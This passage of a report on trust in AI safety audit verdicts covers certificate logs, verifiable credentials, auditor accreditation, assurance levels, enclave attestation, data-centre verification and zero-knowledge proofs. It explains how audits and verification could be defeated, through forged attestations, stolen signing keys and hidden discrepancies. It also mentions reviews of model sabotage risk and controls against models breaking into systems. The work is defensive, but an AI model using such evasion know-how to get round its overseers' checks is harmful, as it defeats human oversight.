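H3 is the hash of entry 3, H23 is the hash of H2 and H3 joined together, and so on. The last entry has no partner, so its hash moves up a level. (The software adds one prefix before hashing an entry and another before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

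An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Someone who holds certificate 3 asks the log for H2, H01 and H456. They hash the certificate to get H3, combine it with H2 to get H23, combine that with H01 to get H0123, and combine that with H456. If the result equals the signed root hash, the certificate is in the log, because getting the same result with a different certificate would require breaking the hash function. The proof stays short as the log grows. Many logs now contain over two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, and an inclusion proof in a log of two billion needs 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

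A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing old ones. Suppose somebody saved the root hash, computed from H01 and H2, when the log had three entries. The operator now supplies H2, H3, H01 and H456. H01 and H2 reproduce the old root hash, and all four together produce the new one. If the operator had replaced entry 1, H01 would have changed and would no longer reproduce the old root hash.

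The operator could still keep two versions of the log, each of which would pass its own consistency checks, and show the false certificate only to its victims. Laurie and colleagues rely on users to compare the signed root hashes they have received, because two conflicting hashes are proof that the operator cannot deny. They leave the method of comparison to later work, so this protection depends on how reliably users compare hashes.

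When opening a page, browsers accept a signed timestamp instead of waiting for an inclusion proof. The timestamp is the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, so a false certificate can be in use for that long before anyone could find it. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit CA, reports several incidents in which important logs missed the deadline. A newer log design, which Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023, eliminates the delay. Browser policies often require timestamps from two or more logs, as a working-group draft at the IETF notes, so to hide a certificate, a forger would normally need more than one dishonest operator.

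Logs don't detect false certificates, so domain owners have to search for them or pay a monitoring company to do it. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes how one such company, SSLMate, searched its 51-terabyte database of every log and found certificates at risk of rejection because they had too few valid timestamps. The logs are also becoming more complete. DigiCert (2026), a large CA, says that Chrome's rules required CAs to start logging every website certificate by 15 June 2026.

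Public logs give CAs an advantage over chip makers when a government is the attacker. If a government secretly ordered a CA to certify a false key for an auditor's website, browsers would reject the certificate unless it appeared in a public log, where the auditor could find it. Checking an Intel quote involves no public log, so a secret order to certify one extra attestation key could go unnoticed for years.

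### Certificate lifetimes

The Forum is also making certificates expire much sooner. The current schedule for website certificates is as follows.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

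CAs may now reuse a check of an organisation's identity for 398 days, down from 825. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which set the schedule for this change, records 25 CAs voting in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple proposed the change, and all four browser makers that voted supported it.

The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as domains and keys change hands. Revocation is supposed to deal with this, but CAs do not always revoke on time, and browsers cannot always reach the services that report revocations. Browsers do enforce expiry dates reliably. Shorter lifetimes will mean more certificates and larger logs, which is one reason *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the log entry into the certificate.

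The argument about ageing also applies to safety verdicts, because the company may change the model after the test. But a safety verdict has to outlast its certificate. A website certificate protects a current connection, whereas a customer may read an audit report a year after the auditor signed it.

### Signing keys and trust lists for audit evidence

If an auditor publishes its verdicts on its own website, the Forum's rules protect anyone who downloads them there, but not anyone who receives a forwarded copy. To include a signature in the file itself, the auditor needs a certificate for its signing key, and the Forum's website rules don't cover such certificates. Other trust lists cover signed documents, such as Adobe's and the European Union's, which C2PA (2025) cites as models for its own.

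C2PA is an industry coalition that sets the standard for content credentials, which are signed records of how somebody made and edited a photo, video or other file. It created an official trust list in January 2024. Certificate authorities on this list issue certificates to products, such as cameras and editing programs, that have passed C2PA's conformance and security evaluation. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that participants in the programme's first phase had to "self-assert" that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. An organisation that set up a trust list for AI auditors would also be tempted to accept self-assertion so that it could launch quickly. It would also have to decide who was competent to audit, which is much harder than establishing who owns a key.

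C2PA's method for handling expired certificates would transfer easily to AI safety verdicts. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a second list, of time-stamping authorities. The signer's software sends a hash to one of these authorities, which signs it together with the time. Years later, a reader can confirm that the signer's certificate was valid at that time, even if it has since expired. Thieves could exploit this, though. If somebody steals an auditor's key in March and the auditor notices in May, a forged verdict with an April timestamp will look valid unless the revocation is backdated.

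Retiring a trust list is also slow. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026, but validators may still consult it, and files signed under it remain valid under the old rules.

### Logs for software and verdicts

Software developers already publish signed statements about their programs in logs. Sigstore, an open-source project, lets a developer sign in with an existing account, such as an email account, and issues a certificate that lasts only minutes. It then records the signature in a public log. Developers no longer have to guard a signing key for years, but anyone checking the signature must trust the company that runs the account. Microsoft also runs a log for signed statements about software.

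*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general design for such logs, called SCITT. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement about a product. For a safety verdict, the issuer would be the auditor and the product would be a model, identified by its hash. The log's operator checks that the statement meets the log's registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt containing a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the operator's public key can check the receipt offline. The operator doesn't need to read the statement, so an auditor could register an encrypted report and give the decryption key only to a regulator.

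*Attestable Audits* also publishes its results in a transparency log, and a shared standard would let the same software read many auditors' logs. The IETF hasn't finished that standard. In August 2026, the document defining its programming interface was still with the editors, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

SCITT lets issuers give all statements about one product the same identifier, so a customer who was shown last year's pass could search for this year's failure. However, the search finds only registered statements. A company could commission five audits, register the one it liked and not disclose the other four, and the log would contain no errors. Requiring auditors to register each audit before it starts would help a good deal, because missing results would be easy to notice. Birkholz and colleagues accept that their design doesn't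 prevent issuers from being dishonest and only holds them accountable. They also allow operators to protect a log with trusted hardware, in which case its readers are again relying on a chip maker.

### The chip maker as a private CA

Some designs try to do without CAs. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) describes how two people who meet in person can sign a contract with their phones. A secure chip in each phone generates a key and obtains an attestation that the key is in genuine hardware. Each phone then displays its signature and attestation as an animated code for the other's camera. No CA takes part, but on an iPhone the attestation leads to Apple's root certificate, and on Android Google's service has to check it. Diikun concedes that the trusted party has only moved "from a CA to the hardware manufacturer".

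The enclaves used in AI audits also depend on a certificate authority. Intel's root certifies keys, which certify other keys, which sign the enclaves' reports. This makes Intel a CA, though a private one that vouches only for its own products. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026), which presents a verifier that works with several makes of processor, assumes that the certificate system behind the hardware roots is secure.

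A private CA of this kind has a clear advantage because it doesn't have to identify strangers. Intel made the chips and put the secrets in them. Someone can fool a public CA with a forged letter, but would have to steal a key or get inside help to obtain a false certificate from Intel.

However, the CA/Browser Forum has rules for website, code-signing and email certificates but none for attestation keys, so it doesn't require chip makers to log their certificates, publish audit reports or keep lifetimes short. The root certificate for AWS's enclaves lasts 30 years, longer than the limit of about 25 years that the Forum sets for website roots.

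### Where the case could fail

The case for trusting CAs depends on their identity checks being right. Their checks on domains are now quite good, but their checks on organisations depend on company registers and letters, so a relying party who has never heard of an auditor should not be much reassured by the auditor's certificate.

It also assumes that everyone protects their keys, but the rules are stricter for CAs than for their customers. A CA must keep its private keys in certified hardware and use multi-factor login for every account that can issue certificates, while its customers only have to promise to take "all reasonable measures" to protect their keys. An auditor with a dozen staff and a signing key on a laptop is probably a much easier target than the CA that issued its certificate.

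Somebody also has to read the logs. Banks and large websites pay for this, but a small AI evaluator may not think of it. Cost shouldn't be the obstacle. Feisty Duck puts the cost of running one web certificate log of the newer design at about $10,000 a year, and a log of AI safety verdicts would be far smaller. Rival companies and journalists would have good reasons to read it.

The most doubtful assumption is that a root programme, meaning the team at a browser maker that manages its trust store, would act. These teams are careful about website certificates. DeBlasio (2025) recalls in *Discussion* that when Chrome first accepted logs of the newer design, it still required at least one timestamp from a log of the older type, in case the new software failed. But a CA that certified a false auditor's document-signing key might not have broken any rule these teams enforce, because they police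 website certificates. Apple, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they have more of a stake in safety verdicts than in ordinary websites. For verdicts, the browser makers' role would have to go to someone else whose refusal has serious consequences, such as a regulator, an insurer or a group of large customers.

A reader who relies on a false certificate may not be compensated either. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, a CA that followed the requirements may disclaim liability beyond what its policy specifies, and one that broke them may still try to limit what it owes. The same rules require non-government CAs to cover browser makers' losses in most cases.

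## The case for trusting the auditor who issues the verdict

A certificate authority can disclaim most liability because it promises so little. An auditor who signs "this model is safe enough to release" promises much more, and no chip maker or certificate authority makes that kind of statement.

Suppose a model refuses 98 out of 100 requests for help with making a nerve agent. An enclave can show that the number was 98. Whether 98 is good enough depends on what the other two answers contained and how easily a patient user could get more of them. The company could write a pass mark into the test program so that the enclave reports a pass or a fail, but whoever chose the pass mark would then have made that judgement before seeing the answers.

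An auditor can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. An enclave runs only the program that both sides approved beforehand, but an auditor who can read the company's records and talk to its staff may discover an internal version of the model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call the mistake of assessing only the public model "portfolio blindness". They also warn that a company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test, and neither change would alter the hash of the weights.

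Finally, the auditor is named, so customers can ask for its reasons, a court can order it to hand over its working papers, and future clients can choose another auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that financial auditing results improved once lead auditors had to sign their findings, and they suggest the same rule for AI.

Outside testers have already found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. The testers were the UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

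### Verifiable credentials

A signed verdict needs a format that software can check. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials Data Model in May 2025. The format suits any signed statement about a person or thing, such as a university degree. The issuer (the university) signs claims about a subject (the graduate). The holder, usually the graduate, keeps the credential and shows it to a verifier, such as an employer's software. For a safety verdict, the auditor would be the issuer, the model the subject and the AI company the holder.

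| Part of the credential | What it would contain in a safety verdict |
|---|---|
| Issuer | An identifier for the auditor, from which software can find the auditor's public key |
| Claims | The model's hash, the test's hash, the score and the auditor's conclusion |
| Validity dates | When the verdict takes effect and when it lapses |
| Status entry | The address of the auditor's status list, and this credential's position in it |
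| Proof | The auditor's signature over everything above |

The status list lets the auditor withdraw a verdict early. In the W3C's companion standard, the list is a string of at least 131,072 bits, with a position for each credential. The verifier downloads the whole list and looks up one position, where 0 means the credential stands and 1 means the auditor has revoked it. The list is this long for privacy, since the auditor would otherwise learn from each request which credential somebody was checking. The auditor also signs the list, so nobody else can reverse a revocation.

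An issuer can also keep a list of suspended credentials and lift a suspension later. Reversible suspension would suit AI audits well. Brundage and colleagues want a verdict to lose force automatically when the company makes a material change, until the auditor has reviewed the change. The difficulty is deciding which changes are material, and they say there is no consensus on that yet.

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that the signature is valid and that the auditor has not withdrawn the verdict. The W3C standard states that this verification does not cover whether the claims are true. Anybody can be an issuer, so an AI company could set up its own auditing institute, generate a key and issue itself a credential that passes every check. The standard leaves verifiers to decide which issuers to believe, and on which subjects.

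*AIAuditTrack* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes that decision in advance. The producer or manager of an AI system writes the credential document and submits it to an approving authority. Software records each approval or rejection on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. This is an advantage over a credential that the holder can keep private. The paper calls the approving authority a CA, but this CA would have to judge the substance of each application, which is an auditor's job. The CA is also "preset", so trust in its decisions depends on who chose it.

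### How an auditor gains standing

Most readers can't investigate an auditor, so they look for somebody who has. To accredit an auditor, an outside body examines its methods, staff and safeguards against bias, then lists the kinds of work for which it found them adequate. The list matters as much as the certificate, because a firm accredited to check password policies has not shown that it can assess a model's knowledge of pathogens.

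Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that neither a background in testing models nor one in assurance qualifies anyone to assess everything. People who test models understand how they behave and how attackers might use them, while people from the assurance profession understand internal controls and evidence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in readers demanding accreditation, but the point about expertise is still right.

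A register would let software check an auditor's accreditation. It would be a signed list of recognised auditors, with their public keys and the claims each may make, and would work like a browser's trust store with auditors in place of certificate authorities. Brundage and colleagues also imagine a public tracker that shows each AI company's stated policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

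Licensing is stricter because the law bars unlicensed auditors from doing the work. Firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, with power to fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments could appoint members of its board so that no single government controlled it.

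All these arrangements move the root of trust up a level. A reader who relies on a register no longer has to judge the auditor, but must trust whoever runs the register. This is an improvement if the register's operator knows more than the reader and has less reason to lie than the auditor.

An auditor can also build a track record that readers can judge for themselves. One who has published 40 verdicts, only one of which was contradicted by later events, deserves more trust than a newcomer with a certificate. But AI auditors have short records, and the models they tested go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If two competent teams often disagreed, a signed verdict from either would deserve much less trust, even if both were honest.

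### Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The January 2026 paper has 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or would benefit if more companies bought audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI. The paper is therefore partly a young profession's argument for itself, but it is unusually frank about how far an auditor's verdict can be trusted.

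Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check a leading AI company's safety and security claims and its practices. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true |
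| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internals of key systems; logs, decision records and staff interviews | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
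| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

The last column is the most useful to a relying party. Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud, so a customer who suspects that an AI company would lie to its auditor gets little reassurance from an AAL-1 verdict, even if its signature is valid. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, because they thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but both dates look optimistic.

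Auditors need far more access than running a set of questions requires. To find out the worst a model could do, they need a version without its guardrails. They may also need incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of how the company used its computing power, since a large unexplained gap in those records could mean an undisclosed model. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The company should also promise not to look at, keep or train on the auditor's questions without consent.

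Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company and that payment must not depend on the result. They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client. Other professions commonly set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client, which they concede may be hard to meet in so small an industry. A firm with only six clients paying equal fees would earn almost 17% from each. The rule is stricter at AAL-3, where the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

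### The place of hardware attestation

Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation mainly for AAL-4, where it helps show that a company has not secretly trained or run a forbidden model. Even there, auditors also check the chip maker. They test samples of its hardware to destruction, looking for tampering, rather than simply accepting its signature.

At AAL-2, the paper describes a different way to confirm that the tested model is the one in service. The auditor computes a statistical fingerprint of the model's behaviour and compares it with the public service's outputs. Unlike the Cambridge protocol, this doesn't require the provider to run its service in an enclave, so it could work with the many providers that don't offer one. It is weaker evidence, though. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers need to understand the limits of such fingerprints better, and that there has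 been little work on whether they can reveal a changed system prompt or filter.

An AAL-2 auditor has rerun some of the company's tests and compared the audited model with the deployed one, so the auditor's word on execution and deployment is somewhat better than a bare assertion. The reader still can't see that evidence and has to believe the auditor's account of it.

The paper also suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could remove the need for a trusted third party once they become fast enough. That may be true for claims that somebody can define mathematically, but "safe enough to release" is not such a claim.

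Reserving attestation for the top level makes sense for a whole company, because nobody could yet attest its computers, but it seems too cautious for a single test. AVERI judged answers from an enclave in the Google pilot only months after the paper came out, and an auditor at any level could ask for the same arrangement.

### Who audits frontier companies now

The government institutes have had some of the best access. Brundage and colleagues report that a few collaborations gave them access to internal documents and a model's written reasoning, as well as ordinary queries. A June 2026 US executive order, covered by Newsday, set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part. The institutes don't depend on fees from AI companies, but they answer to politicians and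 struggle to match the industry's pay.

METR, a non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems. Each had the expertise and no reason to flatter the other, but a customer might reasonably question a verdict from a direct competitor.

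Accountants and insurers are also moving into AI auditing. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that insures AI risks. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed this work at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the companies had a lot of influence over timing, scope and publication. Some companies' safety reports mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. An unnamed evaluator has no reputation at stake, so the main argument for trusting auditors doesn't apply to it.

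Pressure to hire auditors has since grown. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

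The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Each is also to announce by that date how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

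The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they might audit against exist. They have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The announced dates do not require them to publish a verdict, let alone sign one.

Desai had identified a larger gap a month earlier. The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a team for a year with access to everything, another could hire a firm to check a few documents the firm had helped write, and both would have kept the promise. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues had wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit, but the accord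 does nothing towards that. The accord will probably create a lot of demand for auditors without giving customers a way to tell good ones from bad.

### What could make the auditor's word worthless

A relying party who trusts the auditor assumes that the auditor was competent. This is a lot to ask of one organisation, since an audit may need specialists in biology, network security and corporate governance, as well as people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities. Even specialists' tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, so the lead auditor's signature would also cover work it may not be able to judge.

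The auditor must also have seen enough evidence to support the verdict. A good report lists what the auditor examined and what the company withheld, but outsiders may get only a summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish that summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The credential should include the audit's scope and assurance level among its claims, so that software can reject a credential based on a three-week test when the buyer asked for a year's investigation.

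Independence is harder to show in a credential. The auditor can disclose its fees and shareholdings, but not how much it wants next year's contract. The failures at Enron and Wirecard are often cited as warnings about auditors who depended on a few large clients.

The better an auditor's reputation, the more a forger gains by stealing its signing key. The status list offers little protection against this, because the W3C standard makes the status entry optional and a forger can leave it out. Verifiers should refuse any verdict without a status entry, but a forger could still point to an unused position in the auditor's real list, where the bit is 0, meaning "not revoked".

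The argument from accountability also depends on errors eventually coming to light. If a bridge falls down, the failure is public and people can find out who certified the bridge. A model that helps a criminal does so in a private conversation, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. Cautious wording in the auditor's conclusions also makes errors harder to prove. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing, which would remain true even if the model turned out to have it.

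Liability also has limits. An auditor that earned $500,000 from an audit could not pay for a disaster that cost billions, so beyond a certain point greater liability does not make it more careful. It may instead refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which Brundage and colleagues consider a real danger. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, drawn narrowly enough that the AI company or the auditor remains liable for any harm. Auditors probably need some such protection before any will audit the most dangerous models, but the more they have, the less they stand to lose from a wrong verdict.

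## The case for relying on no single root

Intruders at the certificate authority DigiNotar issued a fraudulent certificate for Google, and auditors approved Enron's accounts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how researchers in 2025 forged an Intel attestation report that contained nonsensical measurements but passed the standard checks with the status "UpToDate". These roots can still be useful, but anyone relying only on the one that failed would have had no warning.

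Some researchers therefore want evidence that remains trustworthy if any one root fails. This matters particularly for safety verdicts because people rely on them for months or years. If somebody later finds a flaw in one maker's processors, every earlier verdict that depends on those processors alone will be in doubt, because a forged report would look the same as a genuine one.

### Legal compulsion and rival states

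Governments can deliberately make a root fail. The essay on permissionless TEEs gives the example of the national security letter, a US government demand for records that forbids the recipient to tell the customer about it. The government issued over 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The essay's author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

According to the paper, a government could make a cloud company tamper with the network, the firmware updates and the other software around an enclave, and could make a chip maker hand over the keys of individual processors. The government would need both to read everything in the enclave, but the chip maker's signing keys alone would be enough to forge a verdict.

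The author admits that part of this is speculative, especially the claim that Intel and AMD keep the necessary keys. National security letters are also meant for customer records such as billing details, so a demand for signing keys would probably need another legal power. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google until 2025, thinks no cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business. That argument is reasonable for an American bank choosing an American cloud, but much weaker for a foreign government, which has to consider what American courts and agencies could order.

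Governments already distrust each other's hardware. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied, and US regulators have refused to authorise new Huawei telecoms equipment since 2022. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that a state will never trust a chip made elsewhere, even after inspecting it. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

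In support, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical doping of its silicon. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. If Cankaya is right, no improvement to Intel's certificates will persuade the Chinese government to accept an Intel-signed verdict on an American model.

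### The same audit on several makers' processors

The simplest remedy is to repeat the audit on enclaves from different makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that every step of their protocol can run independently on each maker's enclaves. The company and the auditor could run the same test on Intel, AMD and AWS enclaves and publish three reports. Each reader could then choose which maker to trust, or insist that all three reports agree.

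Under the stricter rule, where all three reports must agree, a forger has to forge every one, because a single uncompromised platform would give a different result and expose the fraud. But a reader who accepts any one valid report is worse off than with a single maker, because the forger can attack the weakest platform. Forgers of website certificates do the same when they look for the most careless CA in the trust store.

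Secrecy gets worse under either rule. Each enclave has to decrypt the weights and the questions, so a single broken platform can leak them. The weights are an AI company's most valuable asset, and it could reasonably refuse to triple the number of places where someone might steal them. Secure multi-party computation, which splits a secret among several machines so that none holds all of it, would avoid this, but it adds a lot of delay and network traffic. The auditor could protect its questions by sending a different third to each platform, but then it couldn't compare different platforms' answers to the same question.

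Platforms can also produce different results without any tampering. The same compressed model's MMLU scores varied by four points across the Cambridge prototype's three set-ups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's word choices. If a forger changed a score by two points, the change could pass for normal variation. The auditor would have to fix the random choices in advance, and scores might still differ because different processors can round numbers differently.

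The platforms may also be less separate than they seem. A large model would probably run on NVIDIA GPUs whether the main processor came from Intel or AMD, so NVIDIA would be a root in both cases. Physical attacks, which neither Intel nor AMD guards against, might defeat both. All three enclaves would run the same test program, and a bug in it could produce three genuine signatures on one false result. All these makers are also American. Adding a Chinese processor in a Chinese data centre would help with that, but an American AI company seems very unlikely to send its weights there.

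### Verification without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya tries to avoid the trade-off between integrity and secrecy by letting each side use its own computers in a guarded room. The draft describes a hypothetical agreement between rival states, in which a data centre's owner might collude with its government to cheat, and the inspecting state might try to steal the owner's secrets.

1. Simple devices called network taps sit on the cables in and out of each group of AI servers. They hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner an identical copy of what the inspector receives, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
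2. The owner keeps the original traffic, or a way of reproducing it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre, and fails the check if the data is missing or has the wrong hash.
4. At least three small clusters of computers in that room repeat the computation. The owner trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last. They have different hardware and software.
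5. The clusters compare their conclusions, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. Both sides see exactly what leaves.

The only parts both sides have to trust are things like fibre splitters and one-way optical links. These contain no logic, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope.

Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are hard to protect from tampering. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device give the work to an ordinary AI processor without revealing the answer the owner recorded. The device then compares the two answers. A tampered processor could still return a wrong answer, but it couldn't fake a match without knowing the recorded one.

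An agreement might allow data centres to run only models on an approved list, and require models to pass a standard set of safety tests to get on it. The taps and the re-runs would then show whether the deployment claim was true, that is, whether the data centre was running the approved models.

Random checks keep the amount of re-running manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies 1% of the records. If the owner falsifies only 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya argues that this risk of detection should deter a state that wants to remain in the agreement, because it could lose more from being caught once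 than it gained by cheating.

The inspector's computers handle the owner's weights, so secrecy depends on guards, shielding and control of the cables. Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter. The room may need only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But a country with many data centres would need either many such rooms or a safe way to bring the data to a shared one.

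Requiring all three clusters to agree has a drawback too, because it gives each party a veto. A state that disliked a result could make its cluster disagree and blame a fault. Cankaya would limit how many faults a party may have before it is suspected, but leaves the rules of the investigation to later work. That is a serious gap, because deciding whether a mismatch is a malfunction or a violation is likely to be the most political part of the arrangement.

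Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable within months using existing components. Nobody has built it, and open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to supply them with power. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that such tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause AI training signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres, relying on inspectors and satellites, and using the tools to let the centres reopen later.

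### Rounding errors and re-execution

Running the same model twice on the same prompt can give different answers, even with no deliberate randomness. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Language models add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests the machine is processing. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then change.

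A re-run that doesn't match is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Cankaya thinks the owner can solve this by recording five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With this record, other hardware can imitate the original order of additions and get exactly the same result. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

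The alternative is to accept small differences. *DiFR* (2025) statistically compares the original answer with a re-run, and can detect a provider that has secretly compressed its model. This should be good enough to catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model. It may not be good enough between rival states, because a cheat can hide information in the tolerated differences.

Both methods need someone with access to the weights. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have that access, so they must still trust whoever does the re-execution.

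### Zero-knowledge proofs

An AI company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model gave a certain output for a certain input, without revealing the model's weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and the proof is tied to that commitment. Anyone can check the proof without special hardware, and no chip maker has to sign anything.

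Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the proof can be so much shorter than the computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a large sum. A method called sumcheck replaces checking a sum of about a billion terms with 30 short rounds. In each round, the company must answer a random challenge. A false sum will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. A hash can generate the challenges, so the checker doesn't have to be present. For operations that aren't sums, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

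The company must account for every intermediate number in the model, which makes proofs slow to produce. In April 2026, Bicakci still called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. By November, two new systems had handled models of that size or larger. One is FlashProve, built by Anthropic and academic collaborators. Pogorelec (2026) reports its performance in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg (2026) describes the other system in *Sable* and compares the two.

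| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Cost of proving, relative to running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
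| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | Every token, the random choices and the decision to stop |

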